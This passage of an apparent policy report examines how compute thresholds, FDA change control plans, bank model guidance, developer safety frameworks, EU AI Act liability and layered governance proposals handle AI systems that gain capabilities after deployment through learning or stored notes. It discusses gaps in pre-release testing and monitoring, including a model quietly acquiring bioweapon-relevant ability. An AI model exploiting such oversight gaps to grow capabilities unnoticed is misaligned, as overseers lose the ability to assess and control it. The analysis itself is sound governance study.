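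California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses a training-compute threshold. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Whether a capability gain without a release requires a report therefore depends partly on the developer's own policy. Data accumulating in one customer's store would probably not require one, because the developer has not released anything.

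Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025) that thresholds based on training compute are vulnerable to continual learning, because compute will become a less reliable sign of capability if models keep improving in use. He adds that there could eventually be as many different models as users. Audits before release would have the same weakness. In his example, a model passes a check for its ability to help with biological weapons, then gradually gains that ability through ordinary work at a pharmaceutical company or a university laboratory.

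He was writing mainly about general-purpose models whose weights change during use, which were still hypothetical in December 2025. But a document in the context window can already have a similar effect, as it did with O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models.

### Plans agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed procedure for approving changes in advance. It regulates medical devices, including software that interprets scans or test results. A manufacturer may submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again for each one.

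The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts, which might look like this for software that checks brain scans for signs of stroke.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | Retrain the model every quarter on scans from new types of scanner |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change | Release a version only if it finds at least 90 per cent of strokes in a separate set of test scans |
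| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will control the risks | Check whether finding more strokes also produces more false alarms |

If the next version finds 93 per cent of strokes and passes the other tests, the manufacturer can release it under the plan. If it finds only 88 per cent, the manufacturer must keep the old version in use. Making the software look for brain tumours as well would normally require a new application, because the plan covers only strokes.

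A plan can include changes that the software makes automatically and changes that differ between hospitals, so the approach is relevant to systems that learn locally. In principle, it isn't limited to changes in weights, because the FDA authorises changes to a device as a whole. But the guidance deals mostly with retraining, and its procedure would be hard to apply to every note that a system saves. A manufacturer would probably have to set limits on the store of notes instead, such as which kinds of note the software may save and how well it must perform on a daily test.

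When a doctor adds a patient's earlier scan to the software's context window for comparison, the doctor is using the device and probably not modifying it. The FDA would expect the manufacturer to have tested that use before approval. An afternoon of similar scans in the context window could make the software better at reading the next one, but a change control plan would probably not apply.

In 2011, long before language models were common, US bank supervisors issued guidance that covered models that adjust to new data. The guidance, SR 11-7, recommended comparing the predictions of the original and adjusted versions with actual outcomes. Suppose a bank's model recalibrates itself every month. The original version predicts that 4.0 per cent of a group of loans will default, and the recalibrated version predicts 4.6 per cent. If 4.5 per cent default, the bank has evidence that the recalibration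 improved the forecast. If the recalibrated version does worse, the bank should reconsider the adjustment before relying on it.

The guidance also called for validating material changes, which could include a gradual change that became large enough. But it defined a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates, so it fitted credit scores better than written answers about accident reports. It was also addressed to banks and did not require approval for each recalibration. The insurer could still make the same comparison with a saved copy of its original system.

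### Developers' own frameworks

Leading AI developers also publish frameworks that describe when they will test their models for dangerous capabilities. They revise these frameworks often, so the versions described below may not be current.

| Framework | Trigger for a new assessment | Would one customer's growing store trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other ways to bring out more ability | Not by itself, though the six-month trigger did not require a new release |
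| OpenAI, April 2025 | A significant change in how people can use a model that makes its earlier safety reports no longer reasonably applicable | Probably not, but introducing a memory feature might |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A later version with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance | Probably not, because the trigger refers to versions of the model |

*Effective compute* is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. Under Anthropic's 2024 rule, a model whose effective compute rose from 100 to 300 units would not meet the first trigger, but it might meet the second after six months. The second trigger came closest to covering gradual change, but it concerned better methods of using a model, and a developer could comply by testing the model with an empty store.

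OpenAI's wording is the broadest of the three because it depends on whether earlier reports still apply. If a developer evaluates a model without memory and then gives it a memory store that lasts for months, the tests no longer cover the system customers use, so there is a good case for testing again. The case is weaker once the memory feature is in place, because filling the store changes the customer's system without any new decision by the developer.

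Under all three frameworks, a developer cannot react to a gain it doesn't know about. The insurer's notes may be on its own servers, and its contract may prevent the supplier from reading them. The frameworks are mainly the companies' own policies, so a customer that wants notice of such changes should require it in the contract.

### Who is responsible for what a system learns?

Wilf-Townsend illustrates the liability problem with an insurance case. A developer takes effective precautions to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software company retrains the model for insurers. An insurance agent uses the resulting product for some time and unintentionally causes the model to change until it discriminates illegally against clients.

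The agent, the software company and the developer could each arguably be held liable. The agent's use caused the change, but the agent may have been unable to detect it. The software company chose to adapt a general model to an industry with known risks of discrimination. The developer has the most expertise, but the model it delivered did not discriminate. Wilf-Townsend does not choose between them. His main concern is that learning in use separates knowledge of a model from control over its abilities. Today, the companies that create a frontier model's abilities are also best able to test them, whereas a user who changes a model may know very little about how it works.

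He considers the case easier if a user deliberately trains a system to break the law, because he sees a strong argument for holding that user responsible. Even then, liability may not deter people who are hard for the authorities to find or too poor to pay damages. The developer might share responsibility for making such changes possible.

The AI Act is clearer about high-risk systems. Anyone who makes a substantial modification to one becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. In another of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys software that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then adds its employees' performance reviews and attendance records, uses the software to decide on promotions, and has it analyse video recordings of candidates. If the original assessment did not foresee these changes, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification and become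 the provider.

It is less clear who has modified a system that takes its own notes. The deployer supplied the data, but the provider designed the rule that turned the data into notes. If a recruitment system becomes unfair after ordinary use, the provider seems more responsible because it decided what the system could learn. The deployer seems more responsible if it uploaded years of biased hiring decisions against the provider's instructions. Records of who added each entry would help settle such a dispute.

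A gain in capability can also encourage people to use a system for something new. Suppose the insurer's managers notice how well it compares conflicting statements, and ask it to compare job applicants' accounts of their experience. If this changes its intended purpose to recruitment, the insurer could become the provider of a high-risk system. CERRE describes similar cases, where staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates, and says it is unclear when such use would make the customer a provider. A low threshold would turn many ordinary customers into providers.

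Under the July 2026 amendments, the original provider must still give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, explain the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and allow targeted access for testing. The European Union can fine companies that breach this duty where its AI Office supervises them, and national authorities can do so in other cases. The duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. An insurer that plans a high-risk use should therefore check for this restriction before it buys the system.

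### Governing more than the model

Goemans and colleagues use the term *model-level governance* for measures that depend on what a model can do, such as testing it for dangerous abilities before release and then adding safeguards. These measures work less well if developers cannot bring out abilities that users later find, if they cannot control the abilities they do find, or if a missed ability would do more harm. Goemans and colleagues focus on the first problem and argue that testing before release may become structurally inefficient as more of a system's ability comes from outside the model.

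Developers could partly adapt their tests by estimating what a person with given resources could get a model to do within a given time, rather than trying to find the most it could ever do. For a system like the insurer's, that might mean asking what a competent team could achieve in six months with 10,000 private records. Developers could also watch public leaderboards, forums and code collections for new ways to improve their models, and retest the models when these appear. This monitoring would catch a widely shared technique, but not what one company's system learned from private claims.

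They also want four other kinds of governance. One of these, *system governance*, gives duties to companies that build products on top of models. Most such products do not extend what AI can do, so Goemans and colleagues would concentrate on those that are much more capable than the model inside them. The company that builds a product is often best placed to test it, and the model's developer can help by explaining what its own tests did and did not cover. Finding the few products that matter is difficult because there are so many. A system that becomes unusually capable only after six months at one customer would be especially easy to miss.

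*Entity governance* concerns how an organisation makes decisions, including its reporting channels, safety committees and rules for extra reviews. It suits gradual gains fairly well, because an organisation can trigger a review without waiting for a new version. Wilf-Townsend points out that rules applying only to developers are limited, because much of the change may happen after the model has left their control. Extending the rules to deployers would help, but small organisations may lack the expertise. Goemans and colleagues add that licensing could favour established companies and that internal rules can turn into box-ticking.

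*Agent governance* controls what an AI agent may do and how it deals with other agents. Its measures include identifiers that show which agent took an action, limits on access, and rules for communication. These measures do not require anyone to know exactly how capable the agent has become. If the insurer's system can't approve payments, it will do less damage if it gets better at constructing convincing claims. Such limits are less useful for a system that mainly gives advice, since people may act on its answers themselves.

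*Cloud governance* relies on the companies that run models for others. They could verify customers' identities, scan selected activity for signs of misuse, or look for unusual computing use. Goemans and colleagues think these signals would work best together. A host might inspect specific records only if a classifier flagged dangerous content, computing use rose sharply, and neither fitted the customer's known business. But scanning raises serious privacy and contractual problems, and nobody has yet studied its feasibility in depth. Computing use is also a poor sign of capability gained from stored notes, because notes can reduce the number of steps an agent needs, as they did in ReasoningBank.

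Some gains will get past all of these controls, so Goemans and colleagues also recommend measures to limit harm in the outside world. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whatever tool the customer used to design them.

Critics could reply that so many layers would stretch limited resources and create confusing, inconsistent rules. Goemans and colleagues accept that some of their proposals may prove unworkable, but argue that governments and companies should examine them before model-level governance has clearly failed. Google DeepMind, where most of these researchers work, might benefit if more duties fell on others. The case for system and entity governance is the most relevant to the insurer, because the insurer already has the store, the test questions and the authority to stop using the product, whereas a regulator would first have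 to learn that the system had changed.
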